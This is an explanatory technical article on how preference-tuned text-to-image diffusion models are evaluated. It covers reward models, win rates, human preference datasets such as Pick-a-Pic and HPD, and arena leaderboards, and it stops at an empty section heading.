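# Evaluating Preference-Tuned Text-to-Image Models on Human Preference Datasets

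## What preference tuning changes and what an evaluation can claim

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns from a very large collection of captioned images to produce images that resemble them, which may differ considerably from the images users want. Developers can then apply preference tuning, which is further training to make the model produce images that people prefer or that a model of human preferences scores highly. The model before this step is the base model, and the model after it is the tuned model. An evaluation compares the tuned model with the base model or another rival, and usually reports a result such as "people prefer our images 65% of the time". Interpreting that result requires some knowledge of how the images are generated, how the tuning works, and who or what judged the images.

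### From prompt and seed to image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as learning to reverse a process that destroys images. During training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real image and have a neural network predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts, often for about fifty steps, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion and its relatives run this loop on a compressed version of the image to reduce computation.

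The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the sampler returns the same image, but a new seed gives a new composition. Each model can therefore produce many different images for a prompt, and a test with one seed per prompt includes only one of them.

The guidance scale controls how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt (c) and one without it (u), and the sampler combines them by a formula that Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, set out:

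prediction = u + w × (c − u)

Here w is the guidance scale. If one value in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then w = 1 gives 0.3 and w = 7 gives 0.9. Setting w above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect.

Guidance scale affects which images people prefer. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared images that a single model made at different guidance scales and found that users usually preferred those made at 9 to those made at 3. A tuned model that runs at a better guidance scale than its base can win for that reason alone.

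### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The raw material of preference tuning is the preference pair: two images made from one prompt, with a label that records which one somebody preferred, or that they tied. To turn many such labels into a score, researchers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each image A has a hidden score r(A) for its prompt and that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

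Suppose image A has a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time. With equal scores it predicts an even split, and with a gap of 2 it predicts 88%. Adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. Only differences between images for the same prompt are meaningful, so a score of 1.2 on its own is not evidence that an image is good.

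A reward model is a network that estimates r from a prompt and an image. Its developers train it to make the recorded choices probable by minimizing the total penalty over all pairs, where the penalty for each pair is −log P(the choice that the person made). In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, this way, treating a tie as a target of one half for each image. A much larger recent reward model comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where visitors vote between images from competing models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained it on about five million of those votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

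*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers train reward models on comparisons but use them to score single images, and that this one score has to cover beauty, fit to the prompt and everything else that influenced the original voters.

### Tuning on pairs, and tuning against a reward model

One family of methods trains the generator directly on preference pairs. The best known is Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique from language models. DPO raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the base model. For a diffusion model the probability of a finished image is out of reach, since it would mean adding up every denoising path that could have led there. Diffusion-DPO uses prediction error as a substitute. In the restatement by Jiang and colleagues, the method adds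 noise to both images of a pair and has the model in training and the frozen copy predict that noise. Writing E for the squared error of the model in training minus that of the frozen copy, and k for a positive constant, the loss is

−log sigmoid(−k × [E(preferred) − E(rejected)]).

Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.50 on both images. If the model in training reaches 0.48 on the preferred image and 0.51 on the rejected one, the bracket is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, and the loss falls. The objective depends only on the gap, so errors of 0.52 and 0.55 also give −0.03 and the same loss, even though the model has become worse at reconstructing both images. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) raise a related complaint about the data: when both images in a pair have flaws, the label identifies the less bad one but provides no information about what a good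 one would look like.

Later methods keep this scheme but change the training pairs or how the tuned model is used in sampling. Chen and colleagues used 512 pairs in which the preferred image is a professional photograph and the rejected one is a copy with a damaged region. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, started from 7,459 human-labelled pairs and made extra rejected images by distorting the preferred ones. Jiang and colleagues ran both the base model and the tuned model at each sampling step and added a multiple of the difference between their predictions, much as guidance does with predictions made with and without the prompt. A model can therefore be called "preference-tuned" even if people did not compare the images in its training pairs.

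The other family is reinforcement learning against a reward model. The generator makes new images during training, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely. *CANDOR* (2026) describes a widely used version, Flow-GRPO, in which the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the spread of scores across the batch. For example, if four images score 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, their average is 1.25, and with a spread of 0.5 their relative scores are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The update pushes the generator toward the first two images and away from the others, while a penalty keeps it close to the base model. Ban and colleagues used a related method on FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, and drew 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every update.

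For an evaluator, the practical difference is the source of the training images. Direct training on pairs uses a fixed set of images, often made by other, older generators. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new images that nobody has labelled and relies on the reward model to judge them correctly. Both methods change the network's weights, and so change the output for every prompt and seed, including kinds of prompt that no preference pair covered.

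### Three claims that need different data

Reports on tuned models tend to conflate three claims: that a reward model predicts human labels, that a tuned model scores higher on a reward model, and that people prefer the tuned model's images.

Testing whether a reward model predicts human labels requires human-labelled pairs that were not used in its training, but it doesn't require a tuned generator. Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on 500 such pairs, each from a different prompt, giving half a point when either the label or the prediction, but not both, was a tie. PickScore scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. They called this superhuman, but explained that the annotators were the team's friends and colleagues, who had not written the prompts, while the labels came from the users who had. PickScore therefore predicted the preferences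 of the people who wrote the prompts more accurately than outsiders did, on images from the generators of early 2023.

That accuracy does not determine how any particular tuned model will score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator Janus-Pro against HPS, which, like PickScore, is a reward model trained on human choices. The HPS score rose, but PickScore showed no consistent upward trend.

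Showing that a tuned model scores higher requires a list of prompts, images from the model before and after tuning, and a reward model. Such results are common because they don't require human raters. The gains can be very large. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), tuning with Flow-GRPO raised the average score on the reward model used for training from −0.94 to 5.06. If that were a Bradley–Terry gap between two images, people would choose the tuned one 99.8% of the time. That prediction should not be believed without checking it against human choices, because the formula links scores to choices only where the reward model is right, and tuning is a search for high scores, including those that come from the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking).

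Smaller gains can mislead as well. Chen and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that four preference scores rose on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.70 and ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.97. But on the same images, DeQA, an automatic measure of technical image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96, and it fell by a similar amount on a different prompt set. These scores are not enough to tell whether people would notice or mind the loss.

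To establish that people prefer the tuned model's images, researchers have to show people new images from both models. Ban and colleagues did this after first testing with an AI judge. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but a general-purpose AI model chose the tuned images over the base model's only 50.7% of the time when Arena's reward model supplied the reward, and 46.1% when PickScore did. They then added rewards for including what the prompt asks for and leaving out what it excludes, blocked reward for exploits they had spotted, and averaged the weights of two training runs. They entered the resulting model on the public leaderboard, where visitors vote without knowing which model made which image. It earned a rating of 1202, against 1133 for the base model, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. On the usual Elo scale, a rescaled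 Bradley–Terry score, that 69-point gap corresponds to people choosing the tuned model about 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that people prefer the model from the combined recipe. The leaderboard's visitors never voted on the versions tuned on a preference reward alone, so the evidence against those versions still comes from AI judges.

### Win rate, and what has to come with it

The usual summary of a comparison is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the tuned model's image is judged better than its rival's. It is simple, but it depends on how the analyst treats ties. If 100 comparisons produce 55 wins, 30 losses and 15 ties, the win rate is 55% if ties count as failures, 62.5% if each counts as half a win, and 64.7% if the analyst drops them.

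Pooling votes can change the win rate much more. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) had 35 people judge each prompt and let the majority decide the winner. If 60% of people favoured the tuned model on every prompt, the same opinions would give a win rate of 60% when counting individual votes and about 89% under this majority rule.

A win rate can also be computed without any human judgments. Jiang and colleagues report win rate as their main measure and use reward models to make every comparison. Bansal and colleagues report reward-model win rates on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and separately had three people rank images for 100 samples from each. Only the human rankings, which cover a smaller set, are evidence of what people like.

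A claim of preference therefore has to specify four things: which prompts, which raters, which question they were asked, and which rival model.

A tuned model's win rate can shift with the prompts and the judge. The final FLUX.2-dev model of Ban and colleagues beat its base model in 66.0% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts from Arena's users, and in 60.1% on 791 prompts from a public benchmark. Ban and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's simpler prompts left less to improve. They had also picked the best training checkpoint on the Arena prompts, which would favour that set. When a different AI model judged the Arena comparisons, the win rate fell from 66.0% to 57.2%. Human raters differ too, and annotators matched Pick-a-Pic's users only 68.0% of the time.

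What a vote measures depends on the wording of the question. *FOCUS* (2025) describes a study that asked "Which image renders all subjects of the prompt correctly?" and used visual appeal only to break ties. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), six participants judged images for 50 prompts on three separate questions, and the new method received 72% of choices for overall quality, 67% for match to the text and 63% for visual appeal. These are shares among four models, so chance would give 25%, not the 50% of a head-to-head comparison.

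A high win rate may only reflect a weak baseline. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization*, the new method beat the released version of Diffusion-DPO in 79.75% of comparisons judged by PickScore, but it won only 63.62% against a version of Diffusion-DPO that started from a better fine-tuned model. Some studies have no single baseline. The human study in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) compared images from each of three models with images drawn from the other two. Each model was therefore compared with a different mix of images, and the three win rates need not add up the way head-to-head shares would.

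## What the human preference datasets record

What a generator or reward model can learn from a preference dataset depends on who wrote the prompts, who judged the images and what the judges were asked. A few large datasets supply most of the preference pairs in this literature, and they were collected in quite different ways. For one, hobbyists chose between images generated from their own prompts, while for another, contractors ranked images generated from prompts that strangers had written and a chatbot had rewritten. Tuning methods take winners and losers from both datasets in the same form, which makes these differences easy to overlook.

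### Pick-a-Pic: users judging their own prompts

To build Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues made a web app for generating images and recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until the user edited or cleared the prompt. Users only had to pick the image they preferred, so the stored label would be the same whether someone who wanted a dragon chose for the colours, the pose or the number of legs.

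The team had piloted two other formats, one with four images and one with two images but no tie option. The format with two images and a tie option did best on user engagement and agreement between raters.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, all at a range of guidance scales. The two images in a pair could come from different models, or from one model at two guidance scales. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1. A generator trained on these pairs therefore learns, in part, which of a few early models users preferred and at which guidance scale.

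Replacing only the loser also makes the pairs dependent on one another. If image A beats B, then C, then D, the dataset gains three pairs with A as the winner, so one lucky seed counts three times. The version of the dataset in the paper has about 16 pairs per prompt and 133 per user on average, and a small share of prompts supplies a large share of the pairs. To allow for this when they trained PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each pair in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs.

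Because the users were anonymous volunteers, the team had to guard against misuse. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned those who generated explicit content, ran several copies of the app at once or made choices implausibly fast. It also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit it raised from time to time.

The team sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and split them at random into 500 for validation and 500 for testing. It drew one pair for each prompt, so no heavy user or favourite prompt can dominate the test. It also excluded from the training data every pair that shared a prompt with either set. However, a user whose prompt is in the test set may still have contributed hundreds of other choices to the training set. With only 500 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a sampling margin of up to about four points either way.

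"Trained on Pick-a-Pic" can refer to datasets of quite different sizes. The experiments in the original Pick-a-Pic paper used the version now called v1, which has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. The app had by then collected 968,965 choices, and the later release, v2, has more than a million examples. Tuning papers often use fewer, because a tie has no winner to learn from. Diffusion-DPO dropped the ties from v2 and kept 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

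### HPD v2: contractors ranking groups of images

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes HPD v2, a dataset designed to give more control over who was choosing and what they were looking at. Its prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public database of prompts that people had written for image generators, and COCO Captions, a set of descriptions of real photographs. ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts as clear single sentences with fewer style words. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as high fantasy, as a Renaissance oil painting, in the manner of two named artists and also hyper-realistic became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. The rewritten prompts are easier to judge images against, but they are further from what the original users wanted, and those users had no part in the judging.

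Fifty contractors ranked the images for each prompt by preference, and seven more people checked their work. The contractors could consider both how well an image matched the prompt and how good it looked, and each decided how to weigh the two. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a trial, and 61% were hired. Wu and colleagues describe the contractors as average annotators without training in art, although the comparison table in the same paper lists them as "Expert".

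The training split has 107,515 prompts, each with four images ranked by one person. The images come from CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, and for COCO captions one of the four may be the real photograph. The test split has 400 prompts, 300 from DiffusionDB and 100 from COCO. Each test prompt has one image from each of nine generators, five of which do not appear in the training data, and the COCO prompts also include the real photograph. Ten people ranked the images for each test prompt.

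The headline figure of 798,090 choices comes from breaking these rankings into pairs. A ranking of k images implies k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four images, 36 for nine and 45 for ten:

training: 107,515 × 6 = 645,090

test: (300 × 36 + 100 × 45) × 10 = 153,000

Pairs taken from a ranking contain less information than the same number of separate decisions would. If an annotator ranks four images in the order A, B, C, D, preferring A to B and B to C already implies preferring A to C. Six separate choices have 64 possible outcomes, but four images have only 24 possible orders. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the annotator carelessly puts D first, three of the six pairs are reversed.

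The training split therefore comes from 107,515 acts of judgment, and the test split from 4,000, spread over 400 prompts. An error bar computed as though the test split held 153,000 independent votes will be too narrow. In the worst case, where all the judgments on a prompt are perfectly correlated, it will be too narrow by a factor of about 20, the square root of 153,000/400.

The dataset contains 433,760 images, with 430,060 in the training groups and 3,700 in the test groups. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this total as the number of image pairs.

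Ten people rank each test group, so the rankings show whether they split six to four on a pair or all agreed. The training split has only one person per group, so it records both kinds of pair as a plain win.

### HPD v1, ImageReward, MHP and HPD v3

HPD v1 records the choices of Discord users, who picked the best of several Stable Diffusion images. Wu and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on v1, count about 25,000 choices, while other papers give 98,807. The figures could both be right if the larger one counts images, with roughly four per choice. Each choice among four images gives three preference pairs, the winner over each loser, but doesn't show how the losers rank against each other.

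The dataset used to train the reward model ImageReward is larger, with about 137,000 comparisons on some 9,000 DiffusionDB prompts, and its makers also used paid annotators. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these annotators rated match to the prompt, fidelity and overall satisfaction, and gives the total as 410,676 ratings. That is exactly three times 136,892, so the paper seems to count each comparison once for each of the three ratings.

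Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou objected that earlier datasets reduce every preference to one overall verdict. For their dataset, Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP), three annotators scored both images in each pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, for the quality of details such as hands and faces, for match to the prompt, and overall. For each criterion, the team converted each annotator's two scores into a win, a loss or a tie, then averaged the results across the three annotators. An evaluator can then see that an image won on aesthetics but lost on match to the prompt, which a Pick-a-Pic label cannot show.

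The prompts came from DiffusionDB, the prompt-sharing site PromptHero and Kuaishou's own platform for designers. Workers sorted them into seven categories, including characters, scenes and animals, and the team used GPT-4 to write more prompts for the categories that had few. The final set has 66,389 prompts. Nine models generated the images. Kuaishou's internal model, KOLORS, generated more than a third, and Stable Diffusion and its relatives generated most of the rest. In about 20% of the pairs, both images came from the same model with different settings. Comparing these images is closer to comparing a tuned model with its base than comparing images from unrelated models is.

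Zhang and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for validation and 10,000 for testing, and added images from three older, non-diffusion generators to the test set. Each prompt yields an average of 14 pairs, so anyone using this split should check that no test prompt also appears in the training set.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes HPD v3, the most recent of these datasets, as having about a million pairs annotated for both looks and faithfulness to the prompt. HPSv3, a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, was trained on HPD v3. PickScore and HPS v2 use the much smaller CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text.

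| Dataset | Prompts | Images | Who chose | What they did | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | App users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | The user who wrote the prompt | Picked one of two, or a tie | 583,747 training pairs |
| HPD v1 | Discord users | Stable Diffusion | Discord users | Picked the best of several | About 25,000 choices |
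| HPD v2 | DiffusionDB after a ChatGPT rewrite; COCO captions | Nine generators and real photographs | 50 contractors | Ranked 4, 9 or 10 images | 798,090 pairs implied by rankings |
| ImageReward data | DiffusionDB | Early generators | Paid annotators | Compared images; rated match, fidelity and overall satisfaction | About 137,000 comparisons |
| MHP | DiffusionDB, PromptHero, a designers' platform, GPT-4 | Nine generators | 170 crowd workers, three per pair | Scored both images on four questions | 918,315 pairs |
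| Arena corpus | Site visitors | More than 100 generators | Site visitors | Voted between two anonymous models | About 5 million pairs |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable because they count different things. MHP's figure is slightly larger than HPD v2's, but it counts each pair once, even though three people judged each pair, giving about 2.75 million judgments for each question. HPD v2's figure counts each annotator's verdict separately and includes pairs that nobody compared directly.

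Accuracy figures are not comparable across datasets either. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain CLIP score, with no training on preferences, on three of these test sets. It matched the human choice 71.2% of the time on HPD v2, 63.7% on MHP and 54.3% on the ImageReward data. The results probably differ because the quality gap between paired images is larger in some datasets than in others. The HPD v2 test set compares DALL·E 2 with some much weaker generators, so even a crude measure can often identify the preferred image. A reward model with 75% accuracy would therefore be only 3.8 points better than plain CLIP on HPD v2, but 20.7 points better on the ImageReward data.

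### Live arenas: from votes to ratings

Live voting sites, usually called arenas, are the newest source of preference pairs. On Arena's site, a visitor types a prompt and votes blind between two models' images. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* breaks down the model's editing matches into wins, ties and losses from the same kind of blind judging. Visitors write the prompts, as in Pick-a-Pic, but the images come from a growing list of commercial and open models in current use.

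The site summarizes the votes as a rating for each model. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of Bradley–Terry score equal to about 174 rating points. A gap of 20 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the time. A gap of 100 points means about 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. If ties count as half a win, these percentages include those half wins. As with reward-model scores, only gaps matter, so a rating of 1200 on one site can't be compared with 1200 on another.

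Small gaps on the Arena leaderboard are easy to overread, including those between the two models that Ban and colleagues tuned and their originals. Their tuned FLUX.2-dev leads its base model by 69 points, but the two ratings have margins of error of 13 and 14 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of 13² + 14², or about 19 points. The gap is then between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to people choosing the tuned model between 57% and 62% of the time. Their tuned version of Ideogram-4, a stronger open model, reached 1224 ± 13, against 1204 ± 4 for the original. That is a 20-point gain with a margin of about 14, or a win rate between 51% and 55%. Tuning probably helped Ideogram-4, but most people shown one image from each version would not notice much difference.

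These percentages are predictions calculated from the models' ratings, which are based on results against the whole pool of competitors. The calculation assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how any two would fare head to head. A direct comparison could come out differently if voters like the tuned model for one kind of prompt and its base for another, or if the tuned model's style happens to do well against particular rivals.

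A model's margin of error depends on how many votes it has. On the overall image board for 3 June 2026, which covered 66 models and 5,367,560 votes, Arena (2026) gave a margin of 11 points to a model with 2,509 votes and 7 points to one with 10,132. More votes eventually stop narrowing the margin. A model with 782,746 votes still had a margin of 3 points, although its vote count alone would imply less than one. One plausible reason is the uncertainty in its opponents' ratings.

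### The image leaderboard in late November 2026

By 29 November 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 88 models. In the art prompt category, which had 953,510 votes, Arena (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first at 1422 and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, at its medium setting, second at 1418. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare followed at 1391, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 at 1376 and GPT-Image-2 at 1375. The four-point lead at the top predicts a win rate of 50.6%, so the first two models are effectively tied if the margins of error are close to the 3 to 11 points on the June leaderboard. The first-placed model's 164-point lead over Reve 2.0, which ranked fifteenth at 1258, predicts a win rate of about 72%.

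A model's rank also varies by category. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ranked ninth for art with 1307 points and eleventh overall with 1296 in the same week, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary that treats gaps within the margin of error as ties.

Some of the same models score much lower on a second arena, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195, followed by Flare with 1189 and GPT Image 2 with 1171, each with a 95% interval of ±9 points. The three ranked in the same order on Arena's board. Sunburst led GPT Image 2 by 24 points here and by 47 on Arena's art board, which correspond to predicted win rates of 53% and 57%. The two sites used different model settings, voters and prompts, so it is hard to say where the difference comes from.

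Rank is a poor way to track a model over time. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 eighth of 37 models in December 2025, with 1152 points. In June it ranked 22nd of 66, with 1151 points. People's opinion of its images had hardly changed, but the rest of the field had improved. For a tuned model, the score gap from its own base model is therefore much more useful to report than its rank.

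In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues conclude that a model's arena rank is a weak proxy for how well it follows prompts. They took 310 long, demanding prompts from Arena's logs, averaging about 430 words, and broke each into around 30 yes-or-no questions about the image. An AI model then answered the questions for images from 11 generators. Recraft V4, 29th on Arena's leaderboard at the time, came fourth of the 11, and HunyuanImage 3.0, 15th on the leaderboard, came tenth.

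Across the 11 models, rankings by human votes and by the prompt-following test have a correlation of about 0.65, so models that people like tend to follow prompts better. The votes came from ordinary prompts and the test used unusually hard ones, which may partly explain why the rankings differ. Still, two models with the same rating can differ a great deal in how much of a complicated request they get right.

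### The Arena corpus

The leaderboard votes are also used as training data. The Arena reward model that Ban and colleagues used on FLUX.2-dev was trained on votes collected between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026 on more than 100 models. About 5 million pairs (5.6 million by another count in the same paper) remained after they removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. Either figure is several times the size of Pick-a-Pic v2.

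They filtered the prompts much more strictly for the tuning stage. An AI model removed requests to edit an existing picture, along with prompts that were very short, depended on obscure names or were not in English, leaving 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. A run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse. But the validation prompts went through the same filter, so the AI-judged win rates on them cover only fluent, detailed English prompts, not everything Arena's visitors type.

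Training on more votes improved the reward model, but most of the benefit came from the first 100,000, which is fewer than the ImageReward dataset contains. Ban and colleagues repeated the first stage of their tuning with versions of the reward model saved after different numbers of votes, and had an AI judge compare the resulting generators with the base model. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the whole corpus. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small increase from 100,000 to 500,000 votes could be noise.

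Outsiders can't easily check this corpus because the planned public release is a set of 1,000 training prompts. Researchers without access to the votes will keep using the older datasets.

### Old images and current generators

The images in Pick-a-Pic and in both earlier versions of HPD come almost entirely from models of 2022 and 2023. Generators have improved greatly since then, as arena ratings indicate. Stability AI's only entry on the June 2026 board had 938 points and the leader had 1384, a gap that predicts people would choose the leader's image 93% of the time. In the November art ranking, DALL·E 3 was 82nd of 88 models and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was 83rd, though both are newer than the Stable Diffusion and DALL·E models that made the images in HPD v2.

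When a method trains directly on pairs and the generator already makes better pictures than either image in a pair, the preferred image is a bad example to imitate, even though the label is correct. The comparison may still be useful, for instance by training the generator to produce a certain kind of lighting. It may also train the generator to avoid mistakes that it no longer makes.

Reinforcement learning avoids imitating old images, but the reward model still has to score new images that look quite unlike its training data. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues warn in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) that reward models with an outdated idea of quality may steer generators back towards the artifacts of older ones. They collected about 70,000 ratings of images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with around 15 people rating each image. Given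 two images, ImageReward picked the one with the higher average rating 57.6% of the time, and the newer HPSv3 did so 67.7% of the time.

This is consistent with the warning but doesn't prove it, because HPSv3 is also a much larger network trained on more data. In addition, people in this study rated the aesthetic quality of single images, which ImageReward's annotators did not do.

The tuning runs on FLUX.2-dev allow a more direct comparison, because Ban and colleagues ran the same first stage with PickScore, which was trained on images from 2023, and with their own 2026 Arena reward model. According to their main AI judge, the Arena version beat the base model in 64.2% of comparisons and the PickScore version did so in 58.1%. A second AI judge reversed the order, with win rates against the base model of 56.1% for Arena and 61.1% for PickScore. The older preferences were therefore not obviously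 worse, even on a 2025 generator. However, these runs combined PickScore with separate rewards for following the prompt, which may have made up for some of its weaknesses.

No experiment here isolates the effect of the images' age. The Arena reward model differs from PickScore in architecture and number of votes as well as in the age of its data. Isolating the effect of age would require training two reward models of the same design, one on pairs from 2023 and the other on an equal number from 2026, and having people judge the generators tuned on each.

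How much a dataset's age matters also depends on the generator being tuned. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) trained SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2, two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL, on Pick-a-Pic v2. Some of the images in Pick-a-Pic come from Stable Diffusion XL variants, so the examples are close to what these generators produce. They are much further from what a model like FLUX.2-dev produces. Before training, a developer can generate images for a few hundred of the dataset's prompts and have people compare them with the dataset's preferred images. If the untuned model wins most of those comparisons, training directly on the pairs pulls it towards images that people like less than its own.

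## How tuned diffusion models are usually tested

Researchers mostly test preference-tuned models in the same way, whatever the tuning method. They tune a copy of an open generator, often on Pick-a-Pic, and use both the copy and the original to generate images for a fixed list of prompts. Several reward models score both sets of images, and the paper reports mean scores and win rates. Some papers add a small human study. The details vary between papers, and some of these differences can change a win rate by ten percentage points or more.

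### The usual procedure

In *InPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a typical test on their own variant of Diffusion-DPO. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), two older open generators that are still standard in this research, each on the untied pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2.

Three public prompt sets are common in these tests: the 500 test prompts of Pick-a-Pic, a set called either HPD v2 or HPS v2, and PartiPrompts, which has 1,632 English prompts written to test a wide range of abilities. Both models generate an image for every prompt, normally at the same guidance scale and number of sampling steps.

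One of the PartiPrompts is "A stork playing a violin". Suppose PickScore gives the base model's image 21.9 and the tuned model's image 22.3. The tuned model gains 0.4 on this prompt and gets one win. The evaluator scores both models' images for every prompt, averages each model's scores, and divides the tuned model's wins by the number of comparisons to get its win rate. The evaluator then repeats this with other scorers, usually HPS v2, ImageReward, a plain CLIP score for match to the text, and an aesthetic classifier that rates the image's attractiveness. Three prompt sets and five scorers produce fifteen win rates for each pair of models.

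For the human evaluation, Lu and colleagues asked 16 participants which image they preferred overall, which was more attractive and which matched the text better. They took the three questions from the original Diffusion-DPO study.

Three other papers use versions of this procedure to test quite different tuning methods. Lee and colleagues tuned generators that need only one sampling step. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues used no human choices in their main experiments in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025). They had a language model alter the captions of good images, for example by changing "inside" to "outside", and trained the generator to fit each image better under its true caption than under the altered one. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), Hu, Bai and colleagues had the generator make eight images for each training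 prompt, ranked them with five automatic scorers, and trained on the best and worst.

| Study | Tuned on | Test prompts | Images per prompt | Automatic scorers | Error bars | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Pick-a-Pic v2 | HPD v2 (3,200), PartiPrompts (1,632), Pick-a-Pic test set | 1 | PickScore, HPS, CLIP, aesthetic | None | 16 |
| Cheng Xian and colleagues | Captioned images with altered captions | HPD v2 (400), PartiPrompts, Pick-a-Pic (500), Open Image Preferences (500) | 1, fixed seed | PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, CLIP, aesthetic | None | None |
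| Hu and colleagues | Own images for Pick-a-Pic v1 prompts | HPS v2 (apparently 400), PartiPrompts, Pick-a-Pic (500) | Apparently 5 | The same five | None in the main results | None in the main results |
| Lee and colleagues | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 500 each from HPS v2, PartiPrompts and Pick-a-Pic | 4, from four seeds | PickScore, aesthetic | Yes | 15 |

Some of the image counts are inferred from the printed percentages. With one image for each of 400 prompts, every win rate must be a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, and all of the HPD v2 results from Cheng Xian and colleagues are. On Pick-a-Pic, the win rates from Hu and colleagues are multiples of 0.04 points, which is consistent with 2,500 comparisons, or five images for each of 500 prompts.

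Even when a paper reports error bars, it can be unclear what they measure. Lee and colleagues give the mean PickScore of untuned SDXL-Turbo on Pick-a-Pic as 22.37 ± 0.06 in their main results and as 22.37 ± 1.46 in a later comparison, and describe both as standard deviations. The 1.46 looks like the spread of scores across images. Dividing it by the square root of 500 gives about 0.07, so the 0.06 is probably the uncertainty in the mean. Their tuned model averaged 22.60, a gain of 0.23. That is much smaller than 1.46 but well above 0.06, and only the 0.06 is relevant to whether the average really rose.

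### One dataset name, several tests

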